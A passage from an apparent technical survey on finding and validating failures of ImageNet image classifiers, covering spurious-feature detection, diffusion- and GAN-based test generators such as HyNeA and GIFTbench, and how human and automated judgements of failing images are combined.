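To see what a direction responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a grey image and altered it, within an ℓ2 distance of 30, to make α_l as large as possible. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because this process would produce meaningless noise in an ordinary network. For each class, they took the ten directions whose altered images gave the highest confidence in that class. A person then looked at each altered image, the five training images with the largest α_l, and maps of the pixels involved. They marked a direction as spurious only if all three indicated that it responded to something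 other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

For the test, the researchers ranked nine million OpenImages photographs by α_l. For each of 100 features, they chose 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the feature without the object. The resulting set, Spurious ImageNet, contains graffiti that networks label "freight car", eucalyptus leaves they label "koala", and fountains they label "fireboat" because of the jet of water. In the researchers' examples, networks even label bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes.

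Because these are different photographs rather than one photograph with the bird removed, something other than the feeder could explain the answer. Many of the photographs retrieved for that direction showed red flowers, which hummingbird feeders often imitate, so "feeder" may be too narrow a name for what the network learned. The researchers also kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers gave the wrong answer, so the set can't be used to estimate how often a feeder causes an error, though it can show whether other networks share the fault.

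A photograph of a hummingbird feeder alone has no correct label among the 1,000 classes, so Neuhaus and colleagues scored the networks by AUC instead of accuracy. For the feeder, the AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher "hummingbird" confidence to a photograph of a hummingbird than to a photograph of the feeder alone. They averaged the AUC over the 100 features. A network that ignored the features should score 1.

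| Network | Trained on | AUC | AUC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The ResNet-50 scored low partly because it was one of the four classifiers used to choose the photographs. Comparing pairs of otherwise similar networks is more informative. Training first on ImageNet-21k helped, probably because that larger set has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags. Even so, an AUC of 0.917 means that the photograph without the object got the higher confidence in about one in 12 comparisons.

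The repair, called SpuFix, changes the network's calculation instead of the picture. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious direction from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

new score = old score − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

This requires no retraining. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points of accuracy, partly because it had been classifying some pictures correctly from the spurious feature alone. For example, cropping had removed the puck from some test pictures of ice-hockey pucks. For other networks, the researchers had to find matching directions first. In networks without adversarial training, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the improvement was also much smaller.

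Bykov and colleagues removed features in a similar way when reusing a DenseNet-161 for a new task. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese characters made the new classifier much less sensitive to the characters, and leaving out up to 10% did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

### Faults with nothing to paste

All of these tests start with a feature that someone can name or at least point to. Dunn and colleagues had no such feature for EfficientNet's failures, so they had nothing to add to a new photograph. Other faults can be named but not tested with a simple edit. For example, laying a hammer flat also changes its outline, its shadow and the grass around it. A fault may also require several features at once, as ViT-B/16's "snowplow" error on minivans did. A tester who changed one feature at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

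More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) studies repairs that use edited pictures and notes that these edits cover only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also cites a proof that shortcuts can't in general be identified from the training data alone, because different causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. If every training photograph of a hummingbird included a feeder, the photographs wouldn't show whether the bird or the feeder made the label correct. Someone has to supply that knowledge, either by labelling the feature or by deciding which edits should leave the label unchanged.

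SpuFix changes the network's calculation by subtracting a direction, so it could in principle remove shortcuts that nobody can name. But Neuhaus and colleagues showed people about 10,000 directions and kept only the 322 in which people recognised something that didn't belong to the class. They had no way to tell whether removing a direction would repair the network or damage it if nobody could make out the pattern it responded to.

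## Steering a diffusion model against three pretrained classifiers

A program can also search for failures without anyone naming a feature first, as the BigGAN search did in 2021. HyNeA, which Weissl and colleagues published in 2026, does this with a diffusion model. They tried it on three pretrained ImageNet classifiers: WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and the vision transformer ViT-L-16.

### A new control network for every picture

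HyNeA adapts ControlNet, a method of steering a diffusion model with an extra input such as an outline or a pose. ControlNet freezes the diffusion model's weights and adds a trainable copy of some of its blocks. If F_j is a frozen block and G_j its copy, the combined output is

z_j = F_j(z_{j−1}) + γ G_j(z_{j−1} + c)

Here z is the unfinished picture in the model's compressed form, c is the extra input, and γ sets how much the copy contributes. In practice, γ is a layer of weights that all start at zero, so the combined network at first produces exactly what the original would. The copy gains influence only as training changes those weights.

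An ordinary ControlNet learns from many pictures paired with their outlines. A tester looking for unknown failures has no examples to train on, so HyNeA uses the classifier's response instead. The diffusion model generates a seed picture, such as a hen, from random noise, and the program checks that the classifier labels it "hen". A small trainable layer converts the classifier's scores to the right shape, and they serve as the extra input c. The program redraws the picture, runs the classifier on it, calculates how each trainable weight affected the result, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats these steps until the predicted label changes. For the next seed, it starts again with a fresh copy, so each round of training yields one failing picture.

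The quantity to reduce is

L = ‖x′ − x‖ + [−s_t + log Σ_k exp(s_k)]

where x is the seed, x′ the altered picture, s_k the classifier's score for class k, and t the wrong class the search aims for. The part in brackets, called cross-entropy, equals −log of the classifier's confidence in t. It is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 0.7 at 50%.

The first part is the ℓ2 distance in pixel values. HyNeA penalises this distance but does not limit it, so clouding over the sky behind a palace would add a large penalty. The search therefore tends to find failures that need little visible change, and probably misses many that the BigGAN search could reach. Weissl and colleagues weight the two parts equally, but the parts have different scales. By this formula, changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 5% of its range gives a distance of about 19, several times the cross-entropy at 1% confidence.

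Like the BigGAN search, HyNeA requires the classifier's weights. It also uses a lot of memory because it has to work back through every denoising step.

### Mimicry and GIFTbench

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two methods that need only the classifier's outputs. Riccio and Stocco co-authored the papers on all three methods.

Mimicry, which Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, mixes two pictures inside a StyleGAN. This kind of GAN turns its random input into a separate list of style numbers for each layer. In the version called StyleGAN2, the early lists mostly affect shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. Mimicry draws a seed, finds the classifier's second choice for it, and draws a picture of that second class. For each layer, it then blends the two lists:

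w′ = κ w_seed + (1 − κ) w_target

A hen would keep its shape and take on a cock's colours if κ were near 1 in the early layers and near 0 in the last. An evolutionary search tries 100 sets of κ values, keeps and varies the best, and repeats this for 25 generations.

Mimicry originally searched for pictures for which a classifier rates two classes about equally likely. For the comparison, Weissl and colleagues replaced its objectives with HyNeA's loss. They kept Mimicry's blending, so the altered picture still takes on features of another class and can easily lose those of its original class.

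GIFTbench, from Maryam and colleagues, searches the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, which consists of 16,384 numbers. The prompt stays fixed. From one seed, the program makes 25 slightly different versions of the noise, draws a picture from each, and calculates

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

The search keeps the ten versions with the lowest fitness, joins the first part of one to the last part of another, and adds more noise. If the best fitness doesn't improve, it doubles the added noise. The search ends when the fitness falls below zero, whichever wrong class causes this. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to only two classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

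Weissl and colleagues argue that this search can succeed by breaking the generator. A diffusion model is designed for noise with a variance of 1, so the squares of 16,384 such numbers should add up to about 16,384. The sum exceeds roughly 16,800 only 1% of the time, so raising the variance by 3% already makes the noise unusual. GIFTbench repeatedly adds noise and clips extreme values, which also distorts the distribution. The fitness function does not penalise ruined pictures, which may well change the classifier's answer.

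In their simulations, the chance of such unusual noise exceeds one half after 28 rounds, the average they report for GIFTbench on ImageNet. That average holds for WideResNet-50, but the evaluation counts imply only about 11 rounds for EfficientNetV2-M and 13 for ViT-L-16, so the problem may be smaller for those two models.

### Misclassifications, escapes and cost

The test used ten classes: goldfish, three kinds of shark, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, teddy bear and pizza. The plan was to collect ten pictures per class with each method, although GIFTbench could draw only teddy bears and pizza.

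| Classifier | Method | Misclassification rate | Escape ratio | Classifier evaluations | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25 | 94 |
| WideResNet-50 | Mimicry | 0.82 | 0.52 | 2,498 | 109 |
| WideResNet-50 | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.84 | 700 | 206 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25 | 98 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Mimicry | 0.95 | 0.12 | 2,485 | 110 |
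| EfficientNetV2-M | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.84 | 282 | 190 |
| ViT-L-16 | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 17 | 64 |
| ViT-L-16 | Mimicry | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2,529 | 121 |
| ViT-L-16 | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.75 | 318 | 213 |

The misclassification rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changed. The escape ratio is the share whose final label was neither of the classifier's top two choices for the seed. Every escape is also a misclassification, so the misclassification rate minus the escape ratio is the share that moved to the runner-up class. For WideResNet-50, that share is 100% with HyNeA, 30% with Mimicry and 16% with GIFTbench.

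A low escape ratio shows that a method can steer a picture towards a chosen error. GIFTbench accepts any wrong label, so its high ratio isn't evidence that it is bad at finding failures. The ratio also can't be compared with the 0.07 that Mimicry scored on ImageNet in 2024. Weissl and colleagues describe the two measures as identical, but under the 2024 formula, a picture is an escape only if the seed's class has dropped out of the classifier's top two. If a classifier's top two choices are "hen" and "cock" for the seed and "ostrich" and "hen" for the altered picture, the altered picture is an escape under the 2026 formula but not under the 2024 one.

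HyNeA needed about 1% as many classifier evaluations as Mimicry. Compared with GIFTbench, it needed 28 times fewer on WideResNet-50, 19 times fewer on ViT-L-16 and 11 times fewer on EfficientNetV2-M. Weissl and colleagues quote the WideResNet-50 figure for ImageNet as a whole. The difference in running time is much smaller, because each HyNeA step runs the whole diffusion process in both directions. On WideResNet-50, one evaluation took almost four seconds with HyNeA and about 0.05 seconds with Mimicry.

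Mimicry's evaluation count is also surprisingly high. It used over 90% of its maximum of 2,700 evaluations on average, even though it changed the label for 82% to 95% of the pictures and all three methods were supposed to stop once the label changed. Either nearly all of its successes came in the last few generations, or it kept searching after finding one. If it kept searching, the 1% figure overstates HyNeA's advantage.

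### What people saw in the pictures

A changed label is a failure only if the picture still shows the seed's class. Weissl and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge this for two batches of pictures. Each batch had one picture per class for HyNeA and Mimicry, two for GIFTbench, and an attention check. The workers rated each picture's realism from 1 to 5 and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it showed the class. After the attention check, 11 valid respondents remained for one batch and 9 for the other.

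| Method | Pictures judged | Label preservation | Realism | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |

The realism ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1, so HyNeA's score corresponds to 4 out of 5. Weissl and colleagues define label preservation as the share of images judged to keep their class, but the published averages and standard deviations fit exactly if each "unsure" counted as half a "yes". In that case, plain "yes" answers made up 77.5% of the total for HyNeA, 25% for Mimicry and 42.5% for GIFTbench. For HyNeA, 20% of the answers were "no", so a sizeable minority of its "misclassifications" may not have been the classifier's mistakes.

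The respondents often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four differences between HyNeA and the other methods were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.0000096 to 0.0088. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large and covers all ten classes, so it is probably real. Its lead over GIFTbench depends on four pictures of teddy bears and pizzas, so a single bad picture could have shifted GIFTbench's average a lot.

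Replacing Mimicry's objectives doesn't seem to explain its poor result. Weissl and colleagues used the original objectives in their 2024 study and also reported a label preservation of only 0.188 on ImageNet, although their respondents chose from a list of classes instead of answering yes or no.

The choice of classes makes the judgements harder to interpret. HyNeA pushes a picture towards the runner-up class, which is likely to be "cock" for a hen and another kind of shark for a shark. Many people can't tell an electric ray from a stingray, so they might answer "yes" to a picture that has changed species. The respondents also didn't see the unaltered seeds. If the diffusion model sometimes draws a poor stingray before any alteration, some of the "no" answers weren't caused by HyNeA's changes.

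### A rate of 1.00 for every classifier

HyNeA's misclassification rate is 1.00 for all three classifiers, so it cannot be used to rank them. Like the 2021 failures for EfficientNet, it also doesn't measure how often any of them will be wrong in use. The program can run for up to 2,500 steps and usually needs about 25, so it can nearly always continue until the label changes.

The number of evaluations required might be more informative. ViT-L-16 needed 17 on average and the other two needed 25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance if each average covers 100 pictures. But the number of steps also depends on how close the runner-up was at the start and on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In a separate test, Weissl and colleagues found that very low learning rates could take 20 minutes per picture, while high ones were quick but visibly damaged the pictures.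 To rank the classifiers, a tester could allow the same amount of change for each one and count how many labels changed.

It would also be useful to test each classifier on the pictures that fooled the other two. Weissl and colleagues don't report doing this, but Collins, French and colleagues (2025) did it for a related method in *NatADiff*. They first tried plain classifier guidance, which adjusts the unfinished picture at each denoising step to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class. Their own method, NatADiff, makes two main changes. It averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens patterns that depend on exact pixels. It also mixes in a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger", so that the picture takes on visible elements of the wrong class.

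The table gives the error rates on 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures made to fool a ResNet-50.

| Method | Wrong class aimed for | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | Random | 99.6% | 26–35% |
| Plain guidance | Similar | 99.9% | 30–44% |
| NatADiff | Random | 96.9% | 37–60% |
| NatADiff | Similar | 99.3% | 45–72% |

Collins and colleagues argue that plain guidance often produces ordinary adversarial examples, since the pictures made with and without it look nearly the same. The transfer may be even weaker than the table suggests. Pictures made to fool two quite different networks, with random wrong classes, also fooled the others 29% to 40% of the time. The similar rates suggest that classifiers would get many of these pictures wrong even without guidance. The paper's baseline of 3% to 11% comes from a set of existing images, so it doesn't show how often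 classifiers get pictures generated without guidance wrong.

NatADiff's higher rates may include pictures in which the banana has replaced the burger, so "banana" is the right answer. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that visible defects inflated the rates for pictures that were aimed at random classes and made to fool ViT-H, a large vision transformer.

HyNeA changes the weights of a control network instead of changing the picture directly, but it also follows an ordinary classifier's responses and penalises pixel changes. Its failures could therefore depend partly on patterns that people can't see. Its pictures do change visibly, scoring 0.74 to 0.78 against their seeds on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, but the visible change may not be what altered the label.

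### Failing cases with and without a description

HyNeA produces failing cases but doesn't describe a failure mode. For each case, it outputs a seed, an altered picture and two labels, such as "hen" and "cock". With about ten failures per class, somebody could check whether the hens relabelled "cock" all grew redder combs, but Weissl and colleagues report no such grouping. If the combs had grown, somebody would also have to check whether the birds were still hens.

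An overlapping team took a different approach in Detect, described by Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. They returned to StyleGAN because many of its style numbers control one recognisable feature each. Detect finds the numbers to which a classifier's score is most sensitive, changes them one at a time, and has a vision-language model judge whether the visible change matters to the task. It reports a feature as spurious if the feature is irrelevant and

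|F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ

where F_t is the score for the class and τ a chosen threshold. A classifier that detects glasses, for example, became less confident when the eyebrows or the sunlight changed, and sometimes gave the wrong answer.

This gives the tester a named feature to investigate. The separation is imperfect, so changing one number may alter both the eyebrows and the shading around them. The method also needs a StyleGAN trained on the right kind of picture, and its findings depend on the vision-language model's judgement.

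In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) start with a description of the pictures to test. A tester writes a requirement in the form "if this is in the picture, then the network shall do that". One of their driving examples forbids acceleration if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The program adapts a text-to-image model to training pictures that meet the condition, generates new ones, and checks the network's output. They used four datasets, including ImageNet. Each failure the program finds belongs to a described group, but it can only test groups that somebody thought of in advance.

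In *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model captions an ImageNet picture, a language model chooses details that should not affect the label and changes them in the caption, and a ControlNet draws a new picture from that caption, following the original's edges. The method doesn't use the classifier to make the pictures, so the error rates can differ between classifiers, unlike HyNeA's rate of 1.00. On 125,000 pictures, the error rates were 53.3% for ResNet-18, 45.5% for ResNet-50 and 42.3% for ResNet-152.

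Baresi and colleagues compare these with error rates of 5.3%, 2.6% and 1.5% on the original pictures. The originals can't be typical validation photographs, because a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of those. Its error rate on the new pictures is 18 times its rate on the originals, but only about twice its rate on typical validation photographs.

Some of the changes may also alter the correct label. In the paper's example, a yellow bird turns blue and keeps the label "bird", but ImageNet has no "bird" class. Its classes include goldfinch and indigo bunting, which differ mainly in colour.

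People judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen pictures had kept their label, but they said the same of only 82.7% of a sample that ResNet-18 had misclassified. These results are inconsistent. If ResNet-18 misclassifies 53% of all the pictures and 17% of those have lost their label, at least 9% of a random sample should have lost theirs, or about 28 pictures in 300.

The rewritten captions record what changed in each picture, so they could have served as descriptions of failure modes. A tester could compare the error rates for snowy and sunny backgrounds. Baresi and colleagues report only overall rates, but they did find that all five new versions failed for 33% of the original pictures and none failed for 25%. Failure therefore seems to depend a lot on the original picture, whatever the language model changed.

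## How failing images are judged valid

Images that no longer show their labelled class tend to be overrepresented among the failures, as human judgements of DILLEMA's images suggested. This happens because a classifier that recognises what such an image now shows will disagree with the old label. A tester who doesn't look at the failures will therefore count some correct answers as mistakes.

A person can judge whether a failure is genuine by asking whether the image shows any class from the set, whether it still shows the seed's class, and whether it looks real. The answers often differ for the same image, as examples from Riccio and Tonella show. Sinvad, a test input generator that varies a generative model's input numbers, turned some pizzas into unrecognisable jumbles of unrelated parts. It also altered a 5 on a house number until people read it as a 1, which is a digit but not the seed's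 digit. DeepJanus, which redraws digits as outlines and bends them, made black-and-white house numbers that look nothing like photographs, but people could still recognise many as house numbers.

### Does a fair test have to look real?

Dunn and colleagues argue that it doesn't. If a classifier recognises an unrealistic palace but answers "castle" once clouds appear, they see a problem in how it reaches its answers. They add that anyone who wants a classifier to see as people do should care about its errors on unrealistic but recognisable pictures. Weissl and colleagues disagree. They grant that people may be able to identify the object in a cartoon-like picture, but say the picture is arguably not a valid test.

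Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, take the stricter view that an input reveals a fault only if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and they build this condition into their search. Their generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network in which one half compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the other half rebuilds the picture from the code. Training makes the codes cluster around zero, roughly like draws from a normal distribution. With two numbers per code, the normal density is 0.0585 at (1, 1) but only about 0.00002 at (3, 3), so a picture rebuilt from (3, 3) is more likely to look wrong. The search scores each code for plausibility, which is highest at zero, and for the classifier's uncertainty, and looks for codes that score high on both.

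Even a plausible picture can lack a clear label. Byun and colleagues describe a region where the codes for handwritten 4s and 9s mix, so a picture rebuilt from that region may look like both. A search that favours uncertain answers could easily end up there.

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the test for different purposes. Cartoons are little help in estimating how often a classifier will fail on ordinary photographs, but they can help show whether it relies on the sky. A seed can be compared with an altered picture that is just as unrealistic, so the lack of realism doesn't by itself explain the changed answer. It may make the classifier's answer easier to change, however, so the result still needs checking on photographs. ImageNet also contains cartoon-like pictures, since its validation set includes several hundred pictures of toys, drawings and other imitations.

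### The five-judge vote and the 80% figure

In their 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues asked five people to judge each picture. A judge first saw an unaltered BigGAN picture with the name of the requested class and chose one of four descriptions: it shows that class, it shows something else, it is unclear what it shows, or it shows nothing meaningful. A button opened a web image search for anyone who didn't know the class. If a majority chose the first description, the picture stayed in the experiment. The judges who had accepted the picture then saw it beside its altered version and voted again.

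This procedure stops people who can't identify a redshank, a wading bird, from rejecting an altered redshank for that reason. But it also makes the second vote lenient. If three of the five judges accepted the seed, two votes are enough to keep the altered picture, and those two people can see the original next to it. Dunn and colleagues want classifiers to be right about pictures that unambiguously belong to a class, and a picture accepted by two of five people hardly meets that standard.

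The procedure was repeated for 16 combinations of classifier and altered layers. On average, people judged 192 unaltered pictures per combination and rejected 53, or 28%. The classifier under test had already given all of these pictures the requested label. BigGAN may therefore have drawn features that lead a classifier to assign the label but don't convince a person, or the judges may have been unsure what some of the classes look like.

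The votes were also inconsistent. For one of the adversarially trained networks, judges rejected 69 of 164 unaltered pictures in the test of the first six layers but 43 of 166 in the test of the middle six. Both tests used nearly the same unaltered pictures, so the difference probably comes from the judges.

In 2021, Dunn and colleagues cited these experiments as evidence that BigGAN consistently makes pictures that people would label correctly. That is hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of 28%. The rate may have been lower for the classes in the 2021 tests, which include familiar things such as oranges and palaces, but the 2021 paper gives no separate figure for them.

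According to the same passage, the 2020 experiments found that around 80% of altered pictures keep their label. The 2020 paper and its appendix don't state this percentage directly. The nearest figure they give is that the search succeeded for over 80% of the starting pictures when it could alter all 18 layers. The appendix explains that an altered picture counted as a success only if people thought it still showed the original class. At least 80% of the altered pictures must therefore have kept their class, and the figure probably comes from this.

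It applies to seeds that people had already accepted, though, and nobody screened the seeds in 2021. If 72% of the seeds showed the requested class and 80% of those still did after the search, the share of altered pictures that showed it would be

0.72 × 0.80 ≈ 58%

The true share could be higher or lower. The 2021 search altered only the first six layers and targeted similar classes, such as castle and palace, instead of random ones.

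### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella applied the same check to five test input generators. DeepXplore alters pixels by changing the lighting or adding patches and squares, and DLFuzz does so by adding faint noise. Sinvad and the method of Dunn and colleagues work inside a generative model, and DeepJanus alters outlines. Riccio and Tonella used each generator to produce 100 failing pictures for handwritten digits and 100 for photographed house numbers, always starting from a 5. For ImageNet, they tested VGG16 with 20 pictures of pizza from each generator except DeepJanus, which they left out because they found no good way to represent such complex pictures as outlines.

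A group of 220 online workers judged the pictures, with two workers seeing each one. For digits, the workers chose from the ten digits or said that the picture wasn't a digit of that kind. For ImageNet pictures, listing all 1,000 classes would have been impractical, so the workers chose from "pizza", the class that VGG16 had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". This is looser than the definition of validity, because a real-world object need not belong to any of the 1,000 classes. Offering "pizza" as an answer probably also made people more likely to see a pizza in a vague picture.

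| Generator | Pizza pictures on which both people agreed, of 20 | Valid | Still pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Dunn and colleagues' method | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The perfect score in the last row comes from 20 pictures of one class. If a share p of the method's pizza pictures were invalid, the chance of drawing 20 valid ones would be (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.14, so the result is compatible with up to about 14% of the pictures being invalid. The same bound applies to the share of pictures that no longer show pizza.

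Sinvad also used BigGAN for ImageNet but did much worse. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Sinvad lets the values inside the generative model go beyond those seen in training, which Dunn and colleagues' method prevents. Preventing this doesn't preserve the label in every task. On house numbers, 81% of the pictures from Dunn and colleagues' method were valid, but only 46% of the valid ones still showed a 5.

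The house numbers also show that an image can be valid without keeping its original label. The two people agreed on 74 of Sinvad's house numbers and considered 67 of them valid, but only 6 of those 67 still showed a 5. The classifier may well have read the new digit correctly in the other 61.

### Why the automated validators passed every ImageNet picture

Checking pictures by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training data and measure how accurately it reconstructs a new picture. A VAE usually reconstructs unfamiliar pictures less accurately, so the validators reject a picture if its reconstruction error is too large.

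DAIV sets its cut-off at the value that best separates training pictures from a set of deliberately unsuitable ones, which for ImageNet were photographs of celebrities' faces. SelfOracle sets its cut-off using only the training pictures. It fits a curve to the errors on them, and the tester chooses what share of these pictures to reject by mistake. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which already makes rejections rare.

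Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet pictures, including the six that both people had rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that the VAE learns a huge number of small features, such as edges and textures, and can rebuild almost any picture from them. Sinvad's jumbled pizzas consist of familiar small features in a meaningless arrangement, so the VAE rebuilds them well. It also rebuilds celebrities' faces well, which left DAIV without a useful cut-off.

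With handwritten digits, the validators made the opposite mistake. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted, and DAIV rejected 65. The training pictures all have a black background, so DeepXplore's faint changes to the background made a digit look unlike the training pictures.

Riccio and Tonella describe the validators' overall match with people as good, at 78% accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet was 87%, but a program that accepted every picture would have scored the same. The number of invalid pictures a validator catches is a better measure. Across all three tasks, both human assessors rejected 95 pictures. SelfOracle caught 29 of these, all house numbers from DeepJanus, but it also rejected all 46 of the DeepJanus house numbers that people accepted.

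DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 images. Of these, 30 came from DeepJanus, all of whose house numbers it rejected, and the other ten were DeepXplore's house numbers. DAIV rejected 63% of the DeepXplore house numbers that people had rejected and 60% of those that people had accepted, so its decisions on them were almost unrelated to people's. Neither validator checks which class an image shows, so even a perfect one would have accepted a 5 that had become a clear 1.

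### From raw failures to true failures

For the 2024 comparison of generative models behind GIFTbench, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people and again showed each failing image to two of them. The ImageNet classifier was VGG19, an older network. This time people could choose the expected class, one of the eight wrong classes the classifier predicted most often, another real-world object, or no real-world object.

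Each generative model had 100 starting pictures, and the search used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. The table gives the counts for the smaller of two step sizes.

| Class and model | Usable starting pictures | Raw failures | Valid | Still the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, VAE | 25 | 25 | 23 | 21 |
| Pizza, BigGAN | 99 | 87 | 77 | 36 |
| Pizza, Stable Diffusion | 73 | 71 | 70 | 65 |
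| Teddy bear, VAE | 14 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Teddy bear, BigGAN | 85 | 85 | 63 | 23 |
| Teddy bear, Stable Diffusion | 87 | 86 | 79 | 39 |

A true failure is a misclassified picture that still shows the seed's class. The number of true failures is therefore

raw failures × share that are valid × share of valid pictures that keep their label

The number of true failures is the number of raw failures, times the share that are valid images, times the share of those that still show pizza. BigGAN has 87 × 0.885 × 0.468 ≈ 36 true failures, and Stable Diffusion has 71 × 0.986 × 0.929 ≈ 65. BigGAN found 23% more raw failures, but Stable Diffusion found 81% more true ones. Most of the failures BigGAN loses are valid images that show something other than pizza, so checking validity alone would have left BigGAN ahead, 77 to 70.

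The method of Dunn and colleagues, which scored 20 out of 20 for pizzas, also used BigGAN, so the difference in results must come from the search, the classifier or the questions. Maryam and colleagues mutated BigGAN's input numbers at random, while Dunn and colleagues adjusted its early layers. Maryam and colleagues also offered people eight wrong classes instead of one, which gave people more ways to say that the picture no longer showed a pizza.

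Most of the VAE's failing images still matched their labels, perhaps because its search started from encoded photographs instead of random numbers. But the VAE reconstructed the photographs so poorly that the classifier recognised few of them, which left few images to test.

Larger steps did not clearly make the pictures worse. With steps ten times as large, Stable Diffusion produced 63 true failures for pizza and 46 for teddy bears in far fewer rounds. Maryam and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear decline in quality to the prompts and class labels, which keep directing the model towards the right class, and to the limits they placed on the altered numbers.

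### Making the pictures more typical

A tester can also try to make the generator produce fewer bad pictures in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried this with StyleGAN2. If w is the list of style numbers for a picture and w̄ is the average list, they replace w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation moves the picture towards the average by setting ψ below 1. This usually makes the picture more realistic but reduces variety. When ψ is 1, nothing changes.

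For each setting, the researchers collected 25 failing pictures that had passed an automatic screening. Two people, who knew only the intended class, answered yes or no to whether each picture was a valid example of that class. A scribble and a 4 that has become a clear 9 both get a "no", so the answers don't distinguish an invalid picture from one whose class has changed. The table shows how many of the 25 pictures people accepted.

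| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 13 | 17 | 16 |

The rise from 11 to 20 for digits would happen by chance about 2% of the time, though 20 is the best result from five truncation levels. Chance could easily explain the other differences. The digits also became more alike. Their average difference on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

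In an adaptive version, the program lowers ψ only as far as each seed needs. It obtained 15 accepted digits from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6, so it needed less than half as many seeds per accepted digit. On CIFAR-10, it was no better than using no truncation.

Truncation can hide unknown failure modes. If a classifier fails on unusual pictures, moving every picture towards the average will remove some of those failures along with the scribbles. The acceptance rate may therefore be higher partly because the tests are easier.

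### When the judges disagree

These studies also differ in how they turn several people's answers into one verdict.

| Study | People per picture | Possible answers for ImageNet or, in the last row, small pictures | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, 2020 | Up to 5 | Right class, something else, unclear, nothing meaningful | Majority decides |
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 | Right class, predicted class, other object, no object | Picture left out |
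| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | Right class, eight wrong classes, other object, no object | Counts as not valid |
| Weissl and colleagues | 9 or 11 | Yes, no, unsure | Answers averaged |
| Merabishvili and colleagues | 2 | Yes, no | Discussion until they agree |

Maryam and colleagues say they excluded pictures on which the two people disagreed, but they calculate their validity percentages out of all failures, so those pictures in effect count as not valid.

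The rule for combining people's answers can affect the share of pictures judged valid more than the generator does. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of accepting any picture in a set. A majority of five people would accept 68% of the pictures. Two people would both accept 36%, both reject 16%, and disagree on the other 48%. Leaving out the disagreements gives 36 / 52, or 69%, while counting them as not valid gives 36%. Averaging all the answers gives 60%.

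Sinvad's pizzas are a real example. The published validity rate of 60% is 6 of the 10 pictures on which the two people agreed. Under the rule that Maryam and colleagues used, the rate would be 6 of 20, or 30%. If all 10 disputed pictures were in fact valid, it would be 16 of 20, or 80%. Leaving out the disputed pictures removes the ones that are hardest to judge, where a classifier's error is also most excusable.

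The share of pictures on which people agree can look high just because nearly everyone accepts nearly everything. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

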